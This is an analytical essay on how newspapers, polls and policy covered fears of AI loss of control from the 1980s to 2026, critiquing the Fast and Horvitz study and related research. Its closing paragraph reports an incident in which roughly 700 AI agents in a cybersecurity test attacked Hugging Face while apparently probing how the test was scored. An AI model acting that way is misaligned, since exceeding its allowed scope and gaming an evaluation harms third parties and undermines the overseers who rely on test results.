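Fast and Horvitz collected every article the newspaper published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than three million. They kept only the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left just over 8,000. They worked with paragraphs because people who read a whole article often miss the relevant passage, while a single sentence may not make clear that a pronoun such as "its" refers to AI.

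Three workers then rated each paragraph, for 15 cents a rating. Fast and Horvitz hired them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker used five-point scales to rate how closely the paragraph related to AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. They also ticked any hopes and concerns that appeared in it, from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and "loss of control".

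To get yearly figures, Fast and Horvitz dropped the paragraphs with an average relevance of 3 or less and grouped the rest by article. They divided the number of AI articles in each year by the total number of articles the newspaper published that year, so that an increase in overall output would not look like more interest in AI. They counted an article as optimistic if its average rating was above 3, pessimistic if it was below 3, and expressing a concern if at least one of its paragraphs did.

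AI's share of the newspaper was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. In a summary for HackerNoon, Fast wrote that the share in 2016 was more than four times that of 2009. He and Horvitz did not claim to know why, but they noted that the rise followed both new successes with neural networks and John Markoff's front-page story about Horvitz's panel. One article can hardly explain an increase that continued for six years, so the technical progress is the more likely cause.

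Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also called the two "balanced", by which they must mean that the ratio stayed about the same. The ratio barely changed between 2009 and 2016, but both kinds of article became more common, and the share of the newspaper's articles that were pessimistic about AI roughly quadrupled.

The optimism rating is also a poor guide to whether readers had reason to fear a machine takeover. Fast and Horvitz counted enthusiasm about technical breakthroughs as optimism, but rapid breakthroughs were what worried Elon Musk. An article about the failure of AI projects would presumably count as pessimistic, though it might reassure anyone afraid of superintelligence.

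The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and recent years, which Fast wrote on HackerNoon was perhaps the most surprising finding. Worries about jobs and about machines without ethics also grew, as did hopes for AI in healthcare and education. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined.

### How much weight can 231 mentions bear?

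In thirty years of the newspaper, the workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control. Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if at least one of the three workers had marked it. They had tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by reading every paragraph that any worker had marked as mentioning it and judging whether the worker was right.

| Votes required | Marked paragraphs that really expressed the concern | Genuine paragraphs that the rule kept |
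|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

The 100 per cent in the top row is true by definition, because Fast and Horvitz did not look for paragraphs that all three workers had missed. The bottom row shows that fewer than one in five of the paragraphs that really were about military AI got a vote from all three workers. Fast and Horvitz accepted one vote because many of the concerns were so rare that a stricter rule would have left little to count. They did not repeat the test for loss of control, which is arguably harder to recognise than military AI.

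If the same error rates apply, the yearly numbers are very small:

- 231 mentions over 30.4 years is about 7.6 a year.
- If 81 per cent of them are genuine, that leaves about 187, or 6 a year.
- If the rule had required two votes, it would have kept about 110 of those, or fewer than 4 a year.

These are averages, and the mentions were certainly not spread evenly. AI coverage grew so much after 2009 that most of the mentions probably fall in the last few years, leaving even fewer for the 1980s. The claim that the fear more than tripled uses the 1980s as its baseline, but the data for that decade cover only 1986 to 1989. The number of articles is smaller still, since one article can contain several of the paragraphs.

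Small counts also vary by chance, which can distort a ratio between them. A count typically varies by roughly its own square root, so a newspaper with a steady average of eight mentions a year could easily print five one year and eleven the next. Suppose a newspaper ran 60 articles about AI in a year in the late 1980s, one of which mentioned loss of control, and 150 in 2015, eight of which did. The share would have risen from 1.7 per cent to 5.3 per cent, by a factor of slightly more than three. If one more of the earlier articles had mentioned loss of control, the share would have risen by a factor of only 1.6.

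The workers' mistakes could also have made the rise look smaller than it was. If they wrongly ticked the box for 1 per cent of AI articles in every year, a measured increase from 2 to 6 per cent would really be a fivefold increase, from 1 to 5 per cent. The increase is probably real, since by 2015 the newspaper was reporting the fears of Musk and Stephen Hawking, but "more than triple" is far too exact for data like these. Fast and Horvitz published their annotations as a dataset, so anyone can recount the mentions with a stricter rule.

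### Skynet in the definition

Fast and Horvitz defined loss of control as people losing control of powerful AI systems, "e.g., Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". *Ex Machina* (2015) is a film in which a humanoid robot tricks a young man into helping her escape from her maker. A worker with these examples in mind would easily count a joke about the Terminator as loss of control. Huw Price's furniture-making optimiser, which takes over resources that people need, also fits the definition, but it looks nothing like either example, so a worker might miss it. The 231 mentions may therefore include some film references with no argument and leave out some arguments that don't involve robots. The total doesn't separate these two versions of the danger.

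The count also can't show whether a reporter endorsed the fear. Fast and Horvitz illustrate the category with the alarming second paragraph of Markoff's 2009 article. Markoff reported the panel's scepticism further down, but this didn't affect the count because one paragraph was enough to put an article in the category.

Horvitz had taken part in the debate he was measuring. He and Fast based their list of hopes and concerns partly on the work of his largely sceptical Asilomar panel. In his summary for HackerNoon, Fast called it troubling that public fear had grown while experts had become more sceptical about radical progress in the near term, and he worried about badly considered regulation. None of this would have affected how a worker rated a paragraph, but it may help to explain why the two men presented the increase as a gap between the public and the experts, although they had measured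 a newspaper's coverage.

### Science fiction and doomsday

The newspaper tags its articles with subject keywords. To find which topics were linked with AI in each five-year period, Fast and Horvitz looked for keywords that appeared on AI articles much more often than expected by chance. In their illustration, 25 of the 80 articles tagged "space" are about AI. If one article in a thousand is about AI (an invented figure), we would expect an average of 0.08 AI articles among those 80 by chance, so 25 is a very strong link.

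The link between AI and science fiction in the newspaper's keywords was strongest in the early 1990s, despite the headlines of 2012. Keywords describe an article's main subject, so a passing remark about Skynet would not produce one. By 2012 the newspaper was also connecting AI with many new subjects, such as driverless vehicles and start-ups, which would weaken its link with any older one. In the workers' ratings, however, the theme of AI in fiction became more common over the years. Both results can be correct, because articles about AI may have mentioned fiction more often while a smaller share were about it.

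"Doomsday" is among the keywords for 2010 to 2015, along with "empathy", "cloud computing" and "prostheses". A keyword needed only two articles about AI to qualify for the list, and Fast and Horvitz do not give the number for "doomsday", so its inclusion is weak evidence of alarm.

### A check against Reddit

To check whether the newspaper's trend held for the wider public, Fast and Horvitz looked at Reddit, a large discussion website. They used the workers' ratings to train a program to recognise paragraphs about loss of control by their wording, then ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence". The share of posts about loss of control followed much the same course as the share of newspaper articles.

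They checked the program on 100 posts and found a precision of 0.8, meaning it was correct for four of every five posts it labelled as loss of control. If all 100 were posts it had labelled that way, the true figure could be anywhere from about 72 to 88 per cent. They don't report how many relevant posts it missed. The program had also learned from ratings that contained errors.

A more serious difficulty is that people on Reddit share news articles and argue about them. Musk's talk of demons, for example, will appear both in the news and on Reddit, so the two trends will match even if nobody has changed their mind. The check covers only five years, so it can't confirm the comparison with the 1980s, but it does make it less likely that the recent rise was peculiar to one newspaper.

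### Counts with other methods

Many people in AI believed that negative news coverage, and pictures from *The Terminator* in particular, had made the public afraid of AI. Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal called this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and thought it could discourage scientists from talking to journalists. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they ran AI news from 1956 to 2018 through a Google program that scores how positive or negative a text is, and found no support for the claim that the coverage was negative.

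This agrees with the ratio Fast and Horvitz found, but it doesn't show that the pictures were rare or harmless. A program that scores text doesn't analyze images, such as a metal skull above an article. It may also score tone wrongly, since a joke about robot overlords can contain many positive words. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) objects that such tools are black boxes and warns that an average over several decades mixes current reporting with very old material. An average over 62 years can't show whether the coverage of 2012 or 2014 was alarming.

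Obozintsev (2018) read a smaller number of stories closely for *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware. She searched The New York Times, The Washington Post, USA Today and CNN from 2007 to 2017 for items with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. She found 632 and took a random tenth from each source, 64 in all. She then checked each story for eight frames, and a story could contain any number of them.

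Forty-three of the 64 stories presented AI as social progress. (Obozintsev gives this as 57 per cent, but the correct figure is 67.) Twenty-one, or 33 per cent, used a frame she called "Pandora's box", in which science runs out of control. Nine mentioned fictional AI, usually in a story about danger, and *The Terminator* came up mostly in articles about autonomous weapons.

Because the sample had only 64 stories, the true share for Pandora's box could be between about 21 and 44 per cent. A second reader classified some of the same stories and agreed with Obozintsev about this frame only slightly more often than expected by chance. Still, even 21 per cent is too high to dismiss. Most coverage in this sample was hopeful, but a substantial minority raised the possibility of disaster, and some stories did both.

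Nguyen and Hekman collected 3,098 articles published over 11 years in The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, and found that the tone became slightly more negative. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the articles, so the trend may partly reflect what a few reporters chose to write about. In *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen sorted articles in The New York Times and The Washington Post from 1985 to 2020 by topic. The most prominent were work, art and education.

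According to *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, headlines in popular American outlets became more negative between 2000 and 2019, and more of them expressed fear. Some of the growing worry about AI may therefore have reflected this wider trend in news. Even so, optimistic articles about AI continued to outnumber pessimistic ones in The New York Times throughout the period Fast and Horvitz studied. The gap may have narrowed soon afterwards. The World Economic Forum (2017) reported figures from the AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field, showing that positive articles became less common in late 2016 and negative ones slightly more common.

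### "Existential risk" in British newspapers

The most relevant count for Britain is by Brigitte Nerlich of the University of Nottingham, who searched a news database for articles that contained both "existential risk" and a term for AI (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, 2023). She found about 200 in British newspapers between 2007 and June 2023, and more than 2,000 in English-language news worldwide since 2005. The British total averages about 12 a year across the whole national press.

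Nerlich found that the Cambridge centre put the phrase "on the media map" in 2012 and, together with Martin Rees, dominated the British discussion for some time. But worldwide coverage using the phrase did not increase much until about 2017, so the famous stories about Cambridge, Hawking and Musk came before most of it.

The search terms partly explain this. The centre has "existential risk" in its name, so any article that named it in full was likely to count, even one that treated the subject as a joke. Hawking told the BBC about "the end of the human race", and Musk called AI an "existential threat". Articles about either man would be missing unless the reporter also used "existential risk". Nerlich's figures therefore track the spread of an academic term better than the spread of the fear.

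### Newer studies start later

Researchers have published much more on AI in the news since ChatGPT appeared, but little of it covers the early 2010s. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, found that three leading American newspapers were cautious in tone and wrote more about everyday uses than distant futures, but they studied only the year before generative AI became popular. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3 per cent were positive and 5.1 per cent negative. The ratio of positive to negative, more than three to one, is close to the one Fast and Horvitz found, although headlines are hard to compare with whole articles.

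*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) says the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still "relatively small", and cites Fast and Horvitz on long-term trends. Their study, now nearly ten years old, is still the most detailed count of how often a major newspaper mentioned loss of control of AI between 2009 and 2014.

### The broadcasts nobody has counted

Nearly all of these figures come from newspapers and websites. Obozintsev tried to include the three big American cable news channels, but the database she used had no transcripts about AI from Fox News or MSNBC. It had 56 items from CNN over eleven years, or about five a year, so a regular viewer could easily have missed them all.

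A better count of television coverage is possible. The GDELT Project's *TV Visual Explorer* (2022) gives access to recordings of CNN, MSNBC and Fox News from July 2009 onward, starting in the month of Markoff's article. Stanford HAI (2020) announced another tool, which searches the three channels' transcripts from January 2010 onward. Nobody seems to have used either to publish a count of stories about machine takeover.

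Even that would leave out Hawking's interview on HBO and the History channel's documentaries, and there seems to be no count of radio coverage. The newspaper studies also concentrate on serious American titles, while many of the robot headlines were in the Daily Mail, Metro and The Register. A count of articles gives a story on an inside page the same weight as one that millions of people shared.

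### Rare in the news, common in memory

Complaints about the coverage continued long after 2014. In the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, people in the technology industry describe AI coverage as relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Research on the news better supports the opposite complaint, that reporters are too ready to repeat what companies tell them.

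The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* found that 0.99 per cent of online articles about AI from the beginning of 2017 to the middle of 2019 mentioned killer robots or autonomous weapons, a far smaller share than the complaints would suggest. By comparison, 17.7 per cent mentioned jobs or employment and 2.4 per cent mentioned bias. These articles are later than the Cambridge and Hawking stories, and the killer robots figure does not measure all alarming coverage, because an article about superintelligence need not use either phrase.

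Part of the explanation is that people tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit that Kahneman and Tversky also studied. Someone who read 200 articles about AI in a year might have seen two about killer robots, illustrated with a red-eyed skeleton, and 35 about jobs. A year later, the two about killer robots would probably be easier to recall than any of the 35.

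The results also depend on which stories are counted. Half of the 16 articles that LessWrong readers collected about the Cambridge centre had a picture from the Terminator films, but only 14 per cent of Obozintsev's stories mentioned any AI from fiction. The LessWrong readers collected articles about the end of humanity that interested them, while Obozintsev used a random sample of articles about AI. A researcher who mostly noticed articles about the end of humanity could honestly report that references to the Terminator were very common.

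Research suggests that frightening headlines can change what people think and do even when most of the news is about something else. Samuel and his colleagues started from this earlier research when they studied nearly 70,000 headlines about AI, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025).

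## What did the coverage change?

On 15 January 2015, six weeks after Hawking's BBC interview, the Future of Life Institute announced that Elon Musk was giving it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In the years that followed, politicians discussed the danger from AI and pollsters asked about it. Any of these changes might have happened without the headlines of 2012 to 2014, and the evidence that the coverage made a difference is better for some than for others.

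### Ten million dollars

Earlier that month the institute had held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Musk made his gift after the conference, and researchers were then invited to apply for the money. Many leading AI researchers had signed the institute's open letter, which called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. Musk gave the letter as his reason for the gift. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, reposted as Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them.

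Musk already knew the people who were asking for such research. CSER (2015), reporting the gift, described him as one of its advisers and noted that he had taken part in the conference. Jaan Tallinn had co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the institute. Musk had also talked about superintelligence with Demis Hassabis in 2012, before most of the press coverage, and by 2014 he was generating some of it himself. Private contact therefore explains the gift much better than press attention does.

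The coverage may still have helped indirectly. Max Tegmark had organised Hawking's article to bring the subject into the mainstream, and researchers may have been readier to attend a conference on a well-known subject. Some may have signed the letter because it was calmer than the newspapers. These are reasonable guesses, but confirming them would require evidence from the people who attended and signed.

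The money made a difference. Most of it was for technical research, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics. In July the institute chose 37 projects. It also gave £1 million to the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. The Cambridge centre had had no employees less than three years earlier. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the grant would make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on responses to smarter-than-human machines.

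Reporters described the gift in the same terms as the danger:

- The headline in the Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) introduced an article that said he was helping to save the world, "or so he thinks".
- Engadget's *Future of Life Institute* page lists its story as "Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet".
- socalTECH's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Puts Up $10M To Fend Off Killer Robot Armies* (2015) quoted the institute's much milder phrase, "safe and ethical use of artificial intelligence".

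One of the 37 projects did concern AI weapons. It received $136,000, a little over 1 per cent of the sum Musk gave, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The Future of Life Institute did not seem to mind the publicity. It gave readers a sample of the coverage, including the Christian Science Monitor's, in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015).

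Rodney Brooks and others had feared that alarm would frighten funders away from AI. For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They said that hype might harm their research because people would expect or fear more than researchers could deliver, although many admitted to exaggerating their own promises a little to win grants. Investment in generative AI, which produces text and images, still grew nearly eightfold in a year to reach $25.2 billion in 2023, according to AI Index figures cited in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

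### What reached government documents

Galanos traced the impact of the warnings from 2014 to 2018 on policy documents in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and in a later talk described Hawking and Musk as "influencing AI policy discourse" in those years. A chronology can support that claim by showing that a warning appeared in the press before similar words appeared in an official document, but it can't show that officials would have decided differently without the warning.

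Official documents also don't always lead to laws. In 2017 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding report on AI and robotics. A year later its author, Mady Delvaux, told EUobserver that she had expected the European Commission to propose some regulation and saw no progress. "Of course they agree with everything, but they do not propose action," she said. The Commission was planning an "initiative", but no hard law.

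Galanos concluded in the thesis that when governments began to write AI policies, they had come to understand AI as a narrow technical field with little or nothing to do with replicating intelligence. *WHO and artificial intelligence* cites research that found "remarkable ambivalence" in policy documents, which mix "strong" narratives, in which AI becomes conscious or superintelligent, with "weak" ones about particular applications.

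Politicians spoke much more directly about extinction in 2023. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) list several examples. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" that hundreds of researchers and executives signed. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic harms from future models, but the governor vetoed it. These events followed the release of ChatGPT and new warnings from leading AI researchers, so they are weak evidence that Hawking's statements in 2014 had any influence.

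Even then, not everyone shared the alarm. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords found that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation. It still thought nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

The 2014 coverage left its clearest trace in how politicians talk about the subject. In *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* (Alton, 2025), the committee's chair reported that he had quoted warnings from Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton to give the inquiry its context. One witness told the committee that in 2014 "it was probably only Stephen Hawking and a few of us" thinking about such questions. By 2014 the Singularity Institute had existed for 14 years and AAAI had held its Asilomar meeting,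 but Hawking's fame had made him, in this expert's memory, the person who started the discussion.

In January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether to seek a moratorium on superintelligent AI. One speaker, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate while Donald Trump was president. The politicians had accepted that the subject was serious, but an ordinary problem of international politics held them back.

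### What people told pollsters

In March 2016 the British Science Association published a poll that found 36 per cent of the British public believed AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reported that more people, 60 per cent, thought robots and AI would lead to fewer jobs within ten years. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016), which named YouGov as the pollster, put the survival finding in its headline. The association's chair, David Willetts, told Business Insider's readers that innovators needed to listen to the public's fears.

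To know whether the coverage caused those fears, we would need answers to the same question from before it began. If 20 per cent of the public had seen a threat to survival in 2011, the figure would have risen by 16 points during the years of the Cambridge, Hawking and Musk stories. If 36 per cent had already seen one in 2011, perhaps because they had watched *The Terminator*, those stories would have changed nothing overall. The 2016 poll is consistent with both. Even a rise could have had other causes, such as new films and the first driverless cars.

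The coverage may have influenced pollsters, whatever its effect on the public. An American poll by YouGov asked whether scientists would ever develop "full artificial intelligence", the expression Hawking had used to the BBC, and 78 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely. YouGov's *Four out of ten under-30s think that artificial intelligence will probably lead to the end of the human race* reports that 38 per cent of people under 30 thought human life would be at risk, compared with 17 per cent of those over 65. The headline is stronger than this summary of the answers, because a risk to human life need not make the end of the human race probable.

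Later polls are larger but don't fill the gap. When YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", 19 per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. The total of 46 per cent is ten points higher than the British figure of 2016, but the two polls covered different countries and asked different questions. Someone can also be somewhat concerned about an event they think will never happen.

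YouGov has also repeatedly asked the British public which threats could end the human race. According to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), the share who chose AI rose suddenly after six years of tracking, so the series began about three years after Hawking's BBC interview. The rise came in the year people were trying ChatGPT for themselves and experts were warning about extinction, and the poll can't separate their effects.

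Fear also doesn't necessarily lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. They found that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

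### Do stories about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of the coverage have long argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that is already happening. This complaint predates the headlines of 2012, as the Asilomar panel wanted to direct the public towards nearer problems in 2009. But reporters probably sharpened the division between the two concerns when they left weapons and jobs out of their accounts of Hawking's article.

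AI experts still disagree about which danger matters most. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) includes survey comments from one expert who thought the biggest risk was that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible, and from another who was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

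Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract readers from those harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

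Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of The New York Times, so that the items would differ in content but not in style. Some participants read five items about existential risks, others five about immediate harms, and others five about benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. People in the third experiment rated all three.

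The stories about existential risk did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Even so, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them. If extinction stories distracted people, those who read them should also have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. Hoes and Gilardi found these differences:

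| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 in May supports the idea of distraction, and it did not recur in June. Hoes and Gilardi had written down 69 predictions in advance across the three experiments. With so many tests, about three would look significant by chance at the usual threshold of one in twenty, even if the stories had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold. Only the first difference in the table clearly survived the correction, and it points against distraction. People who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of immediate harm.

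We can infer little about 2014 from these experiments. The participants in 2024 had heard years of warnings about AI, and many had probably used a chatbot, so even the control group knew the subject in a way that Hawking's audience did not. They read five short texts once, whereas a newspaper reader might see robot pictures for years. Participants could also give high ratings to both kinds of danger, but an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose between them.

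The choice of which dangers to focus on matters most in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against the idea that one danger simply distracts individuals from another, but it treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

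Swoboda and colleagues examined this institutional version of the complaint. As they reconstruct it, the complaint is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of extinction had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. They thought ChatGPT explained the investment better than talk of extinction did. They also pointed out that California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic harms but signed others against deepfakes.

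Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some trade-offs. For example, money spent on cleaning a system's training data to reduce bias might do nothing about loss of control. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the answer, but their examples are easy to check. The examples show that governments could attend to both kinds of risk after 2022, but not what editors and officials would have done with their time in 2014 if nobody had mentioned extinction.

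Some people who take the extinction risk seriously welcomed the experiments but not the way Hoes presented them. When she announced the results, she wrote that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* called the phrase "totally inappropriate", but added that the phrase made the finding more credible, because any bias she had was in the other direction. Gilardi was more diplomatic and told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

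### Consciousness, domination and King Midas

Recent critics have looked for science fiction in academic writing as well as in newspapers. In September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched two databases of scholarly journals and found 233 papers on existential risk and AI. They removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit, and at least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81. They concluded that the papers mostly portrayed AI in speculative and human-like terms, and said little about infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies.

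Bareis and colleagues quote one paper in which the long term begins when machines become conscious, and another in which a machine acquires motives once it is aware that it can die. These scholars make the same mistake as the reporters who treated Skynet's awakening as the warning sign, which is embarrassing for the field. But Bareis and colleagues reviewed only journal articles, which excluded Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That book is the source of much of the argument, and its reasoning does not depend on machines being conscious. They also observe that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate.

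Grba (2025) discusses Bostrom's book in *Insidious Imaginaries* and argues that science fiction has inspired several generations of engineers and limited what they can imagine. He sees no reason why software that pursues a fixed goal would invent the idea of domination and adopt it as its ultimate purpose. He also objects that writers such as Stuart Russell treat human interests as if everyone shared them, when people disagree about what they want machines to do.

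The objection about human interests is strong, because "doing what people want" is not a clear instruction when people want different things. The objection about domination is weaker, because the usual argument is about badly chosen goals. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. A machine could likewise cause harm it didn't intend, without wanting to dominate anyone. This argument does not address Grba's doubt that anyone will build such a capable machine.

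Bareis and colleagues want people to pay less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how companies and governments use AI now. Swoboda and colleagues consider a similar proposal, that society could prevent a catastrophe by correcting ordinary human failings such as carelessness, greed and poor regulation. They agree that this would reduce many serious risks, but doubt that anyone could tell which failings matter most without also studying how a catastrophe might happen.

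By late 2026, reporters could rely less on imagination when they covered the risk from AI. In 2012 Huw Price had to ask readers to imagine a machine that did damage while pursuing some other goal, but in August 2026 METR, a group that tests AI systems, published an investigation of a real case. About 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked the company Hugging Face while taking part in a cybersecurity test, and METR thought they had mainly been trying to understand how the test was scored. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, and the Associated Press reported that the heads of AI firms had warned it of the risk. Science fiction has remained part of the subject, as Hoes's joke about "sci-fi doom" showed in 2025, and Horvathova wrote a master's dissertation on its place in British news about existential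 risk.
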